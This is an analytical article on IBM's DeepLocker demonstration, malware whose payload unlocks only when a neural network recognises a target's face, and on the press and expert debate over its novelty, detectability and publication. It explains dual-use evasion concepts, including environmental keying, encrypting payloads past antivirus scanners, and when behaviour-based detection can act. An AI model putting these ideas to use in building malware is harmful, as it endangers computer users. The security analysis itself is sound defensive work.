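# How the press and security experts received IBM's DeepLocker demonstration

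## What IBM showed in August 2018 and how it was reported

DeepLocker is experimental malware (harmful software) that three IBM researchers, Dhilung Kirat, Jiyong Jang and Marc Ph. Stoecklin, presented in August 2018 at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. They built it as a proof of concept, to show that such malware was possible rather than to use it. They hid a harmful program inside an ordinary one and locked it with a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a name or a string of numbers. The harmful program unlocked only when the network recognised one chosen person's face.

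News agencies and trade sites covered the demonstration widely, often with an alarm that some security experts thought was overdone. The dispute is about whether the idea was new, whether existing products would catch it, whether criminals were about to copy it, and whether IBM was right to publicise it or was mostly advertising. Some of the reporting also described a program rather different from the one IBM showed.

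### The problem IBM started from

IBM (2018) announced the work on 8 August in a blog post by Stoecklin, much of which covers the history of hiding malware. Early antivirus programs searched files for known patterns, so from the late 1980s virus writers produced code that kept changing its appearance. In the 1990s they began encrypting the payload, the part of a malicious program that does the harm, so that nobody could read it until it ran. Defenders responded with sandboxes, isolated systems where an analyst runs a suspicious program and watches it. By the 2000s some malware could check for signs of a sandbox and stay inactive if it found any. More recently, attackers have written malware that runs only on machines matching a particular description.

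IBM argued that all of this shares a weakness. The trigger condition, which must be met before the payload runs, has to be somewhere a skilled analyst can look, such as the code, a configuration file or the network traffic. Someone who finds the condition learns who the target is, and can then recreate the condition and watch the payload run. The researchers wanted DeepLocker to demonstrate a trigger condition that nobody could read.

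### What the program did

For a payload the researchers took WannaCry, the ransomware behind one of the big outbreaks of 2017. (Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands money to release them.) They locked it inside a video-conferencing application, together with a neural network that they had trained to recognise a specific person. They needed no special access to that person: publicly available photos were enough, according to Menn (2018), in *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*, the Reuters report on the work. From there the demonstration ran in this order:

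1. A user opens the application, which works as a video-conferencing application should.
2. In the background, the application passes snapshots from the camera to the neural network.
3. As long as the camera shows anybody else, the network produces nothing that will unlock the payload, and the user notices nothing.
4. When the chosen face appears, the network produces the key. The application unlocks WannaCry and runs it.

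DeepLocker differs from a simple face check because it uses a key. If a program just contained an instruction to run WannaCry when the camera sees a certain person, an analyst could remove that condition and examine the payload. As IBM described it, DeepLocker prevents this by turning the trigger condition itself into the key that unlocks the payload, so an analyst without the target's face would not have the key.

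IBM said that this concealed three things, which Truță (2018), in *DeepLocker*, a write-up for the antivirus company Bitdefender, listed as target class, target instance and malicious intent. Target class is the kind of thing the network is looking for, such as a face or some other visual clue. Target instance is the specific face or object, so an analyst who has guessed that the network is looking for a face still does not know whose. Malicious intent is what the payload will do when it runs. IBM reasoned that a neural network is a "black box" whose workings are very hard to decipher, and that nobody can try every possible input to find the one that unlocks the payload. The Inquirer, a British technology site, admired this part. Its reporter wrote, in a passage quoted in a thread on the Wilders Security forum, that people's inability to see how such systems reach a decision was traditionally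 a weakness, and that IBM had turned it into a strength.

IBM said only that the three things stay hidden from an analyst who has the "AI model alone". An analyst would normally have the whole application, and if it keeps passing camera snapshots to a neural network, the analyst can infer something about the kind of target it was built to find.

According to eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, DeepLocker carried everything it needed and did not contact a server run by the attacker. (The sentence in eWEEK is missing the word "not", but the passage makes no sense without it.) Malware often has to contact such a server to fetch instructions or the payload, and defenders often catch it by spotting the connection. Kirat also explained that the team had trained the network beforehand, and that so many legitimate applications now include such models that one more would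 not look out of place.

The researchers did not demonstrate how the doctored application would reach its victims. In its post, IBM asks the reader to "imagine" that millions of people have downloaded it. When the question came up in an interview for SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, IBM answered "upstream", meaning that an attacker would tamper with popular software before it reached its users, as had happened with CCleaner, an infected utility that millions of people downloaded. That is plausible, but it is a hard part of the attack, and DeepLocker did nothing to make it easier.

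### What IBM claimed for it

IBM's post calls DeepLocker "an entirely new class of malware" with a "fundamentally different approach" from anything then in use. The talk abstract on IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) describes "a novel class of highly targeted and evasive attacks". Both texts also stress that DeepLocker was made from existing parts, namely open-source AI models and malware techniques that attackers already used. Stoecklin made a similar point to Sara Peters of the trade site Dark Reading, in an interview that Bizety's *IBM Research and the Looming Threat of AI-Powered Cyber-Attacks* quotes. He said that existing AI technologies "can be combined very easily" with existing kinds of malware. IBM therefore claimed that the combination was new, and above all the unreadable trigger condition.

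IBM made two claims about detection that reporters tended to treat as one. It said that the disguised WannaCry "remains undetected" by antivirus engines and sandboxes, and that human analysts would find the trigger conditions "almost impossible to reverse engineer", or work out by taking the program apart. Neither the post nor the abstract names the products the team tried or gives their number. In the post, IBM also suggests catching such malware by watching how applications behave across many devices and flagging a new one that does something unexpected.

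Truță reported that the last slide of the talk read, "Current defenses will become obsolete and new defenses are needed." IBM made a much weaker claim in its blog post. It wrote of avoiding "most" antivirus scanners and of a challenge to "traditional rule-based security tools", which would leave many current defences effective.

IBM also presented the threat as urgent. The first stated aim of the talk was to raise awareness that threats like DeepLocker "are coming our way very soon". In the same post, IBM said that such malware "has not been seen in the wild to date", meaning that real attackers had not been seen using it against real victims. The next sentence qualified this: "we would not be surprised if this type of attack were already being deployed". Stoecklin explained why to Dickson in *How hackers can use AI to hide their malware and target you*, published by the Daily Dot, an internet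 news site. If such attacks were under way, he said, "they would be extremely challenging to detect". It is reasonable not to expect to see malware designed to be invisible, but the same argument would work for any undetectable threat, real or not. IBM's only positive evidence that this one was close was that its components were freely available.

### How the press handled those claims

Much of the coverage came out before the Black Hat talk. The programme entry, Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin's *DeepLocker* (2018), lists the talk for 5 p.m. on Thursday 9 August. Reuters published its story on 8 August (and gave the day of the talk as Wednesday), and eWEEK also wrote of what IBM "will" show. Early reporters worked from IBM's texts and interviews with its staff.

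Some outlets relied only on written material. SC Magazine (2018) condensed the blog post into a few paragraphs, credited it and added no drama, but left out the statement that nobody had seen such malware in the wild. MSSP Alert (2018), a site for companies that manage other firms' security, kept that statement but opened by describing a "night terror come alive" that made viruses and worms "child's play" by comparison. It then listed IBM's assertions under the words "Here's what we know", presenting the company's description of its own invention as established fact.

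The worst case is Paganini's *DeepLocker* (2018), on the blog Security Affairs. Its headline states that AI-powered malware is "already among us". The article consists mostly of quotations from IBM's post, none of which supports the headline, and it omits the sentence in which IBM said the opposite. A reader who saw only the headline would have believed that criminals were using such malware.

TechRepublic, whose reporter interviewed all three researchers, made a similar slip. The introduction to that interview, Patterson's *How Weaponized Ai Creates A Novel Breed Of Cyber-Attacks* (2018), says the team discovered attacks of this kind, and the summary in *How weaponized AI creates a new breed of cyber-attacks* (2018), from the security news feed Vumetric, also uses the word "discovered". In fact, the team had built such an attack. Defense One's *Tomorrow's Intelligent Malware Will Attack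 When It Sees Your Face* (2018) makes a smaller change. It says AI may make malware "nearly impossible to detect", whereas IBM had used "almost impossible" only for reverse engineering. IBM had also said that its own sample escaped detection, so the exaggeration is modest, but escaping detection in one team's tests does not show that malware is nearly impossible to detect.

Reuters did more reporting than most outlets, but its story was also more alarming. Menn opens it, as reprinted by the insurance trade site Carrier Management, by warning that a "nightmare scenario" may already be here, with AI programs that teach themselves to get past the strongest protection. DeepLocker could not learn how to evade anything. Its makers designed the evasion themselves and trained its network to recognize a face before anyone installed it. IBM shares the blame for the confusion because it also described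 abilities that were not in the demonstration. In its post, IBM moved from DeepLocker to "AI-powered attacks" in general and wrote that in these attacks AI "can learn the rules and evade them". In the TechRepublic interview, the researchers spoke of attacks that would retrain themselves as they went.

Menn did seek comment from outside IBM. Jon DiMaggio, a senior threat analyst at the security company Symantec, said "I absolutely do believe we're going there" and expected detection to become a lot harder. He was supporting the general prediction, and nothing in the story suggests that he had examined DeepLocker. Menn's other outside source, the defence researcher Kevin Hodges, had shown a different kind of program, which tried several methods of attack in succession, at a hackers' conference in New York. Menn also reported that nobody had yet claimed to have caught malware that clearly relied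 on machine learning, though he added that the programs might be too good to catch. He quoted Stoecklin's forecast that such attacks would come to light in two or three years. Silicon UK's *IBM DeepLocker Turns AI Into Hacking Weapon* (2018) soon repeated DiMaggio's remarks alongside IBM's text and a February 2018 report from the Future of Humanity Institute on malicious uses of AI, so a reader of both stories might have counted his endorsement twice.

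#### The Stuxnet comparison

Several of the reports mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that, according to Menn, American and Israeli intelligence agencies had used against a uranium enrichment facility in Iran. Stuxnet acted only on certain configurations of one manufacturer's industrial control systems. IBM had itself cited it as an example of the older kind of targeted malware, whose trigger condition analysts could find and read.

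Menn wrote that DeepLocker showed "a similar level of precision" to Stuxnet's was available to people with far fewer resources than a government. Dickson made the same contrast. They were right about precision, since the researchers had worked with free tools and public photos. But Stuxnet's makers also had to get their worm to the right place and give it a payload that would work on the equipment there, while IBM used an existing payload and assumed the malware would reach its target.

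SecurityWeek took the comparison with Stuxnet further than IBM had. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, analysts reverse-engineered it, and the American government was embarrassed. The reporter argued that if Stuxnet had used DeepLocker's method, it would "(almost certainly)" never have escaped or been reverse-engineered, and that governments could in future mount such attacks with less fear of being named. IBM declined to say whether any state was using the technique. The point about reverse engineering follows if IBM's claims hold, but the point about escape does not, because a hidden trigger condition does not stop a program from spreading. In IBM's own scenario, the malware sits on millions of computers.

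#### The calmer reports

The two most useful articles for an ordinary reader were probably those in eWEEK and the Daily Dot, though both depend almost entirely on IBM for their facts. eWEEK reported that IBM's goal was "not to promote fear about AI" but to get organisations thinking about how attackers might use it. It also reported Stoecklin's statement that IBM had seen no attacker using anything like DeepLocker. It covered defences too, including behaviour-based detection, which spots malware by what it does rather than what its code looks like, and deception, which IBM was researching. Dickson described an example of deception from IBM, a decoy file system that lures malware into attacking fake files while the real ones stay intact.

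Stoecklin also told Dickson that he did not see a threat to the general public and thought attackers would save the method for "specific 'high value' targets". His view seems inconsistent with MSSP Alert's statement that attackers could aim it at consumers, and with Defense One's headline about "your face". He advised the general public to deny camera and microphone access to applications that don't need it. Dickson worried that people with political motives could set such malware to look for a race, gender or religion instead of a person, which IBM had not demonstrated.

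Stoecklin repeated the main points in other interviews. He told Forbes that "Things are going to be AI vs. AI in the future". Biometric Update's *IBM researchers develop biometric malware to prepare for AI vs. AI future* included that quote, along with the observation that social media would supply an attacker with plenty of faces. Dark Reading's *AI-Based POC, DeepLocker, Could Conceal Targeted Attacks* (2018), which introduced the interview with Peters on 23 August, called DeepLocker a proof of concept in both its headline and its summary.

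There was little outright dissent in the first days. SecurityWeek ended its report with Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, who saw "absolutely no reason for panic". On 14 August the German antivirus company G DATA published *Deeplocker* (2018), in which it called DeepLocker "Interesting, but not yet a threat".

### Jiyong Jang's part

The conference programme lists Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin as speakers on DeepLocker. IBM Research's profile *Dhilung Kirat* credits Kirat with leading the study. Jang was a co-author, and the programme describes him as a research scientist in IBM's Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group, with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and a focus on security analytics, including malware analysis. Stoecklin managed the group. He did most of the talking, so many readers probably took DeepLocker for one person's work.

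The coverage includes almost nothing in Jang's own words. Stoecklin wrote the blog post in the first person and named Jang and Kirat as colleagues. eWEEK spoke to Stoecklin and Kirat, while Reuters, SecurityWeek and the Daily Dot named only Stoecklin. Jang took part in the TechRepublic interview, but Patterson credited the answers to the three researchers jointly, so none can safely be attributed to Jang alone. Jang has since risen at IBM and now manages its AI Supply Chain Security team, which includes Kirat, according to IBM Research's profile *Jiyong Jang*.

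## Was it new, and could it be detected?

IBM's claims about reverse engineering and detection are easy to confuse. An analyst who cannot tell whom a program is meant for may still know that it is malware, and security software can stop a program that nobody has reverse engineered. SecurityWeek quoted Stoecklin on reverse engineering, but then summed up DeepLocker as a way of hiding malware that would prevent any researcher "from knowing that it is there".

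*Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, by Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, formally distinguishes two goals of obfuscation. In general, obfuscating a program means hiding how it works. Malware authors instead want to keep a detector from labelling the program as malware before it has run at least once on a target machine. IBM said DeepLocker achieved both goals.

### Environmental keying before DeepLocker

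Stoecklin told eWEEK that DeepLocker was "fundamentally different from any other malware we are aware of". The history of evasive malware in IBM's blog post seems to support this, but it omits environmental keying, an idea that was then 20 years old. Environmental keying means encrypting a payload with a key that a program can derive only from features of the intended target's surroundings.

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) concerns programs that have to run on other people's computers. In one example, an inventor wants to search a patent database for "smoke detector with a snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. The search program carries a scrambled fingerprint of that phrase, which nobody can turn back into the words. It compares this fingerprint with those of phrases in the database, and a matching phrase supplies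 the key that unlocks the program's instructions. However long the owner studies the program, he will learn the idea only if he already has a description of it.

They also described a "directed virus", whose special instructions unlock only inside one company's network because the key comes from the name of a machine there. Someone who examined the virus without knowing its destination could not read those instructions. Apart from the face, this is DeepLocker. (According to a footnote, Riordan had by then moved to IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.)

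Real attackers later used the method. In 2012 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky found Gauss, spying malware with an encrypted payload and more than 2,500 recorded infections, most of them in the Middle East. Kaspersky Lab (2012) reported that the key came from specific system configurations and that the payload was meant for machines with a certain program installed. Its analysts could not decrypt the payload. They tried millions of combinations of known names, according to iTnews' *Kaspersky crowdsources malware encryption cracks*, and then asked the public for help.

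The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *On Gauss* (Cryptography Engineering, 2012), presumed that Gauss's designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unprotected payload researchers had quickly taken apart. If so, SecurityWeek's thought experiment about a Stuxnet that resisted analysis described something that had existed six years earlier. IBM's statement that analysts can find the triggers of earlier malware is also wrong for Gauss, because Kaspersky could see how the program made its key but not which value would produce the right one.

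Okta's *DIY Genetic Malware* (2016) introduced Ebowla, which its makers presented as the first publicly available code for environmental keying. The tool's name was a joke about the security industry's "hype machine". Its makers intended it for people who test companies' defences with permission. They credited Riordan and Schneier, named the malware Gauss and Flashback as earlier cases, and were surprised by how easy the tool was to write.

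IBM was therefore wrong to call DeepLocker "entirely new" if it was referring to a payload that only the victim's surroundings can unlock.

### What the neural network adds

The older method needs an exact value. If the key comes from a computer's name, one different letter gives a completely different key and the payload stays locked. This rules out faces and voices, because no two pictures of a person are identical, even if only the light or the angle of the head changes. DeepLocker's neural network turns many different pictures of one person into the same string, which can serve as a key. IBM could therefore target a person, whereas Gauss's makers had targeted a configuration of files.

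This is a real addition. Even G DATA, which thought the threat exaggerated, called the work "very valuable", partly for showing that attackers could now use face recognition or speaker verification to find the right system. The neural network may also hide a little more than ordinary environmental keying. Asghar and colleagues point out that malware using the older method cannot conceal which features of the computer it reads, such as the user name. It is harder for an analyst to tell what a neural network has been trained to recognize, although its use of the camera reveals something.

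The neural network does not seem to add much protection from antivirus scanners. In *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2020) locked the same payload in four ways, only one of which used a neural network, and submitted the results to VirusTotal, a service that checked them with about 70 antivirus engines. Each version was flagged by one engine. Encryption, which malware writers had used since the 1990s, was enough to get past the rest.

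### How hard the key is to guess

If an analyst knows that a piece of malware makes its key from one of 10,000 program names, a computer can quickly try them all, and will find the right one after about 5,000 attempts on average. A stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the analyst guesses the name and never attacks the cipher. Green made a similar point about Gauss. He thought Kaspersky needed a world-class graphics processor, to search through likely file names and paths, more than a world-class cryptographer.

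The analyst could also try to guess the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The five-bit key that IBM used as an illustration on a slide has 2⁵ = 32, so a person could try them all by hand. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around 10¹⁹ years. The search takes that long only if the key's bits are unpredictable. A program that turns 10,000 names into 128-bit keys can produce at most 10,000 different keys. Unpredictability is usually measured as entropy, which for equally likely values is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 10,000 equally likely names give about 13 bits of entropy, not 128.

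IBM argued that nobody can try every possible trigger condition. That is true of all possible pictures, but an analyst needs only one picture that is close enough. Fewer than 2³³ people are alive, so a key made from a face would offer at most 33 bits of protection against someone who had a usable photo of everyone. No malware analyst has such a collection, but a plausible list of targets, such as the executives of one company, would be far shorter. The IBM team also trained its network on publicly available photos, which an analyst who guessed the right target could find just as easily.

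The network's tolerance for variation also helps the analyst. The network has to recognize the target in poor light and at odd angles, and the more variation it accepts, the more likely it is to accept a stranger. If a random stranger's face produces the key with probability *p*, an analyst will need to try about 1/*p* faces on average to find the key.

Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, tested this kind of guessing on a face login system. The system turned each face into a string of 128 bits and was set to accept a stranger one time in a thousand, so the string gave roughly the protection of ten unpredictable bits. They took 300 users from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs, and tried to open their accounts with the faces of the 5,449 other people in it.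 They opened 289 accounts, or 96.3%. If all accounts had been equally easy to open, the expected share would have been 1 − 0.999⁵⁴⁴⁹, or 99.6%. The actual share was lower because some faces are more "common" than others, as some passwords are.

Guesses also don't have to be random. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) describes artificial faces designed to resemble as many people as possible. Nine of them matched 40–60% of the identities.

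Both studies dealt with login systems, which have to work for many users. A network trained to recognize one person might reject strangers more reliably. *Maximum Entropy Binary Encoding for Face Template Protection* (2015) offers some support for this. It describes a network trained to give each enrolled person a code of at least 256 bits, and neither unfamiliar faces nor a million samples of random noise produced a match. The paper leaves open how much entropy faces have in general, which would determine how well such a system could withstand a larger search.

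Ji and colleagues built the closest imitation of DeepLocker and trained its network on one film star. None of 1,757 other pictures produced the key, so they put the rate of false triggers at zero. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/1,757, or about one in 600. If the rate were that high, an analyst might need to try only several hundred faces to produce the key. Ji and colleagues also argued that, because the key had 128 bits, there must be at least 2¹²⁸ kinds of picture to search through. This does not follow, just as turning 10,000 names into 128-bit keys would still leave only 10,000 names to try.

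IBM's researchers also used Labeled Faces in the Wild in their talk, but IBM Research did not state in its blog post or talk abstract how often a stranger's face would produce the key or how much entropy the network's output had. "Almost impossible to reverse engineer" is fair if the analyst has no idea who or what the target is, but probably too strong if the target is a well-known person's face.

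### What "undetected" meant

IBM's written evidence on detection is thin. In the post and the abstract, IBM does not name the tested products, give detection rates, or make a comparison with an undisguised copy of WannaCry. It also does not say whether any security product was running on the victim's computer when the payload started, which a potential victim would most want to know.

The figures from Ji and colleagues make the claim believable for a file that has not yet been triggered. Their payload was a component of Trickbot, a well-known malware family. On VirusTotal, 57 of 72 engines detected it in its ordinary form, but none of 61 did once they had encrypted it. They conceded that malware of this kind can still be detected by its behaviour after it launches its attack.

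### G DATA's reply

Ralf Benzmüller, who spoke for G DATA's security laboratory, thought that behaviour-based products "would easily recognize Deeplocker". (G DATA sells such a product.) The company's case rests on the following three premises:

1. Once unlocked, the payload behaves as it always did. Ransomware still deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps and still encrypts a lot of files in a short time.
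2. A program that uses machine learning has to call on software libraries, and security products can look for the traces.
3. Malware has been evading analysis for more than 30 years, and detection has improved along with it.

The first premise is the strongest, but it matters when the detection happens. Before the target's face appears, the doctored application only holds video calls and passes pictures to a neural network, so a product that watches for ransomware has nothing to detect. Asghar and colleagues reach a similar result in their formal model, where a detector that watches behavior can in principle catch malware that acts the same on every machine, but not malware that acts only on selected ones.

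When triggered, the application has to decrypt WannaCry to run it. According to IBM's own history, encrypted malware becomes observable in memory at this point. WannaCry had been famous for over a year by the time of the demonstration, so a product that inspected memory would have had a good chance of recognising it.

Afterwards, WannaCry starts encrypting files. G DATA is very probably right that its software would then abort the process or ask the user whether the encryption was intended, though the victim might lose some files first. Benzmüller's post describes no test on DeepLocker itself, so this is also a prediction.

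WannaCry suits G DATA's argument because it deletes backups and encrypts files, which is easy to notice. A payload that copied a few documents a day and sent them out over the internet would do neither, and a video-conferencing application has good reason to send large amounts of data. The first premise would still be true, since the payload would behave the same with or without DeepLocker, but it would be hard to notice either way. SecurityWeek raised a different problem, that a payload could wipe the computer and the evidence with it.

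Targeting also takes away an advantage defenders usually have. When ordinary malware infects thousands of computers, one detection lets an antivirus company protect everybody else. With DeepLocker, the payload might run on a single computer, and whoever detected it there would be too late to warn the victim. *Environmental Keying*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the "crowdsourcing of information" among the things such keying makes difficult.

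The second premise is weaker. Security companies could write rules that recognise machine-learning libraries, but Kirat had already told eWEEK that many legitimate applications contain machine-learning models. A rule that flagged all of them would produce many false alarms. Asghar and colleagues make the same objection to treating every obfuscated program as malware, since honest companies also obfuscate software to protect their intellectual property. Benzmüller also mentions writing a rule for a specific sample once it has been caught, which is much more practical.

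The third premise is true and is a useful correction to talk of a new era, but it does not show that any particular method will fail. G DATA itself wrote that the program logic "is no longer visible by analysing the code" and that analysts would need more techniques. It mostly accepted IBM's claims about analysis but disputed its claims about detection.

### Kolochenko's objection and IBM's countermeasures

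SecurityWeek introduced Ilia Kolochenko of High-Tech Bridge as someone who doubted that DeepLocker would be undetectable, but his quoted remarks were about AI in hacking more generally. He said that AI was still far from outperforming "the brain of a criminal hacker". Criminals already used machine learning to be more effective, he said, but it would not give them any substantially new hacking techniques. He thought existing defences could "reliably" deal with whatever it did produce. This is a sensible answer to the reports of programs that taught themselves to attack, but DeepLocker did not invent attacks, and Kolochenko did not explain which existing defence would find it before it was triggered.

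IBM's advice was closer to G DATA's than their argument suggests. IBM told eWEEK that one way to detect DeepLocker was to use behaviour-based technology that flags an application when it departs from a "known good baseline". This would not help much if the application had contained the hidden payload since its first release, because passing pictures to the neural network would then be part of the baseline. IBM's suggestion of comparing an application's behaviour across many users' devices looks more promising. If a program behaves differently on one computer than on a million others, that computer stands out. However, the difference appears only after the payload has been triggered, and someone has to be collecting the data to detect it.

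IBM also recommended using AI in detectors. IBM's decoy files are especially promising against the quiet payload because legitimate programs have no reason to copy them.

MITRE ATT&CK advises against trying to block environmental keying, partly because the keying may protect computers that the attacker did not mean to harm. It recommends concentrating on the attacker's tools earlier in the intrusion and on malicious behaviour afterwards. In DeepLocker's case, the earlier opportunity would be to detect the tampering with a popular application, before the malware checked anyone's face.

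## Was it a warning or marketing, and should it have been published?

"Hype" here means a claim stronger than the evidence for it, made by someone who gains if people believe it. The word often means only loud publicity, but a charge that vague is hard to test. The definition needs both parts because a company can profit from an accurate warning, and people with nothing to sell can exaggerate.

### IBM's interests and IBM's claims

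IBM stood to gain from DeepLocker, because malware that older security products could not catch would have helped to sell newer ones that used AI. IBM's staff biography of Marc Ph. Stoecklin describes him as the research lead behind Watson for Cyber Security and QRadar Advisor with Watson, two of the company's AI security products. His research subjects included threat detection, AI-supported advisers for security teams and "active cyber deception". IBM recommended nearly the same things in its DeepLocker post, urging defenders to turn at once to AI in detectors, automation that would make security teams more effective, and cyber deception. MSSP Alert pointed out that several prominent security companies were then relying on AI to give their products an edge.

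The overlap does not prove that the post was a sales pitch, since researchers usually believe in the defences they work on. The post also does not name any IBM product.

Some of IBM's claims went beyond its evidence. The post says that of other malware's attempts to hide, "none are as effective" as DeepLocker's, but it describes no comparison. It also says that DeepLocker "has changed the game", although only IBM had ever run the program. In the Reuters story, which Insurance Journal (2018) also carried, Stoecklin called such attacks "the next big thing", and the main reason given was that free AI tools were easy to get. The clearest case is the closing slide, which predicts that current defences "will become obsolete". One demonstration with one payload cannot support that prediction. IBM's own advice also contradicts it, because the company recommended behaviour-based detection to eWEEK,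 and such detection was already on the market.

On the other hand, IBM told eWEEK that it had seen no attacker using anything like DeepLocker. It also named defences and admitted to using existing parts. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably not have done this. The worst exaggeration, that AI-powered malware was "already among us", came from a journalist.

Critics could fairly call the slide and the superlatives hype, but not IBM's central warning, because IBM had shown that attackers could combine free AI models with known malware techniques to hide whom they were targeting.

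IBM's critics also had products to sell. G DATA named both its Behaviour Blocker and its Total Security package in a short reply to IBM, and a security company benefits when customers believe their existing software is good enough. Its untested prediction that its software would catch DeepLocker meets the same definition of hype. Ilia Kolochenko's company, High-Tech Bridge, was also in the security business. These commercial interests are a reason to check the claims on both sides, but they don't show which side was right.

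### A low priority for most companies

A month after the talk, Chris Gonsalves, director of research at the 2112 Group, accepted that DeepLocker worked but questioned who would bother to use it. He told Burt (2018) in the ITPro Today article *Artificial Intelligence Risk* that an attacker would have to put considerable effort into hiding ordinary malware to reach one victim, whose features would have to be well known. "That's nation-state level tradecraft," he said. Most criminals instead try to hit as many people as possible and take their Bitcoin before somebody shuts down the servers that control the malware.

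Gonsalves thought the head of security at an Iranian or North Korean nuclear enrichment plant should be very worried. For everyone else, with tight budgets and too few staff, DeepLocker would be "pretty far down the priority list". He considered talk of AI-powered weapons a distraction until a company had taken basic steps such as dividing up its network and limiting who holds powerful accounts.

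This is probably the best criticism of IBM's urgency. IBM had argued that DeepLocker, unlike the malware of nation states, was "feasible in the civilian and commercial realms", because the tools were free. But free tools don't give a criminal a reason to prefer one victim to thousands. The article mentions one of the exceptions, a company's chief financial officer, about whom a lot is publicly known and whose computer may be worth the effort of a targeted attack. Stoecklin, too, had expected attackers to save the method for high-value targets, so he and Gonsalves disagreed more about how many people needed to hear of the threat than about the threat itself.

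Gonsalves called IBM's work an example of researchers imagining what future attacks will look like, which he considered an important step in improving defences. He also thought that an existing measure, allowing only approved applications to run, could help against DeepLocker.

### IBM's own sceptics

IBM later published a much more relaxed view of AI malware. For *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, Kosinski interviewed specialists from IBM X-Force, the company's threat intelligence and security testing group. The article reports that many security experts regard discussion of AI malware as "a mix of pure speculation and more than a little marketing". It is undated but must be from 2024, because it cites events of February 2024 and places the August 2023 release of a program called EyeSpy "last summer".

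The article does not discuss DeepLocker. Its examples are EyeSpy and BlackMamba, both from the security company HYAS, and a worm called Morris II. BlackMamba, which records what a victim types, uses ChatGPT to write part of its code while it runs. Ruben Boonen, who tests clients' defences by attacking them, did not think BlackMamba or EyeSpy would have any success in his work. He also said he had seen no demonstration of AI making something possible that was impossible before. DeepLocker is arguably a counterexample, because ordinary environmental keying cannot make a key from a face.

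It would be unfair to call this a retraction of IBM's warning, because Boonen and his colleagues were describing the attacks of 2024, and he thought AI malware might need to be taken more seriously if models kept improving. Golo Mühr, who reverse-engineers malware for X-Force, thought criminals would adopt AI once it was common in ordinary software and gave them a decent return. But Stoecklin had told Reuters in 2018 to expect the first cases in two or three years, and six years later his colleagues were telling customers not to worry yet.

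IBM's advice to buyers changed much less than its view of the threat. Kosinski also recommends that defenders use AI, and cites an IBM report in which breaches cost organisations that used AI extensively for security $1.88 million less on average than those that did not use it. IBM could evidently promote AI security tools with or without a frightening example.

### The "vaccine" argument

IBM justified the talk by saying the industry could not wait for real attacks before preparing for them. "We need to examine the virus to create the 'vaccine'," Stoecklin wrote. This justifies telling the public, rather than just studying the problem privately, only if attackers could have found the idea without IBM, defenders needed the extra time, and the talk helped defenders more than attackers.

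There is good evidence that attackers could have found the idea themselves. Environmental keying was 20 years old, a free tool for it had been available since 2016, and face recognition software was easy to get. Kevin Hodges, the defence researcher in the Reuters story, thought that attackers had already started: "Whoever you personally consider evil is already working on this." But this is hard to reconcile with IBM's claim to have created an entirely new class of malware. The more original the idea was, the more IBM revealed to attackers by presenting it. IBM could reply that only the combination was new, but that is a more modest claim than the one in its post.

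The value of an early warning to defenders depends on who was right about detection. If existing products would have stopped the payload, as G DATA believed, the warning would not have helped defenders or attackers much. If IBM was right, a head start was valuable because antivirus companies would have to develop something new and get it to their customers.

IBM said least about whether the talk would help defenders more than attackers, and relied mainly on the comparison with medicine. The comparison is weak because vaccine researchers usually start with a virus that is already making people ill, whereas IBM had to create its own. A vaccine also works against a particular disease, but most of the defences IBM recommended were general, and it could have recommended them without building DeepLocker.

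### What IBM released

How much the talk helped attackers depends partly on whether IBM released a working program. Some reports suggest it did. Binary Defense, a security company, wrote that the researchers "have released a PoC", and Paganini wrote that they had shared one. But "PoC", short for proof of concept, can mean either a demonstration or its code.

IBM most likely released only the demonstration. Its post offers nothing to download, and IBM Research's page for the talk has an abstract and a video. Ji and colleagues mention "the open source DeepLocker", but only after supposing that it might be open source, and they built their own version for their experiments. An attacker who watched the talk would have learned the idea and seen that it worked, but would still have had to write the program, train the network and find a way to deliver the result.

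That may be why hardly anyone seems to have objected to the publication. G DATA, which disputed the danger, called it "laudable" of IBM to show such technology at a conference. Neither Kolochenko nor Gonsalves said IBM should have kept DeepLocker private.

### The wider debate about publishing

People were actively debating at the time whether to publish dangerous research in general. The February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by more than two dozen British and American experts, had warned in a passage Burt quotes that automation would "alleviate the existing trade-off between the scale and efficacy of attacks". For instance, writing a convincing email to one person used to take a lot of work, but AI would let an attacker write thousands.

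Security researchers had long disagreed about releasing tools that criminals could use, and a 2017 case shows the risk. Augustin Inzirillo admitted to KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that he had written Nuclear Bot, a malicious program, as a proof of concept to show that he could get past the security product Rapport. He shared the code privately with "friends", who tried to make money from it. He then posted it on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, mainly to stop others from profiting. KrebsOnSecurity reported that he came to regard this as "a big mistake" because people would reuse the code to steal. Inzirillo had released a finished program, which IBM apparently did not do.

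*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication helps attackers more than defenders. It explains why computer security's tradition of openness often works. Someone who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker, who can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. The fix removes the problem completely, and an attacker might have found the flaw anyway.

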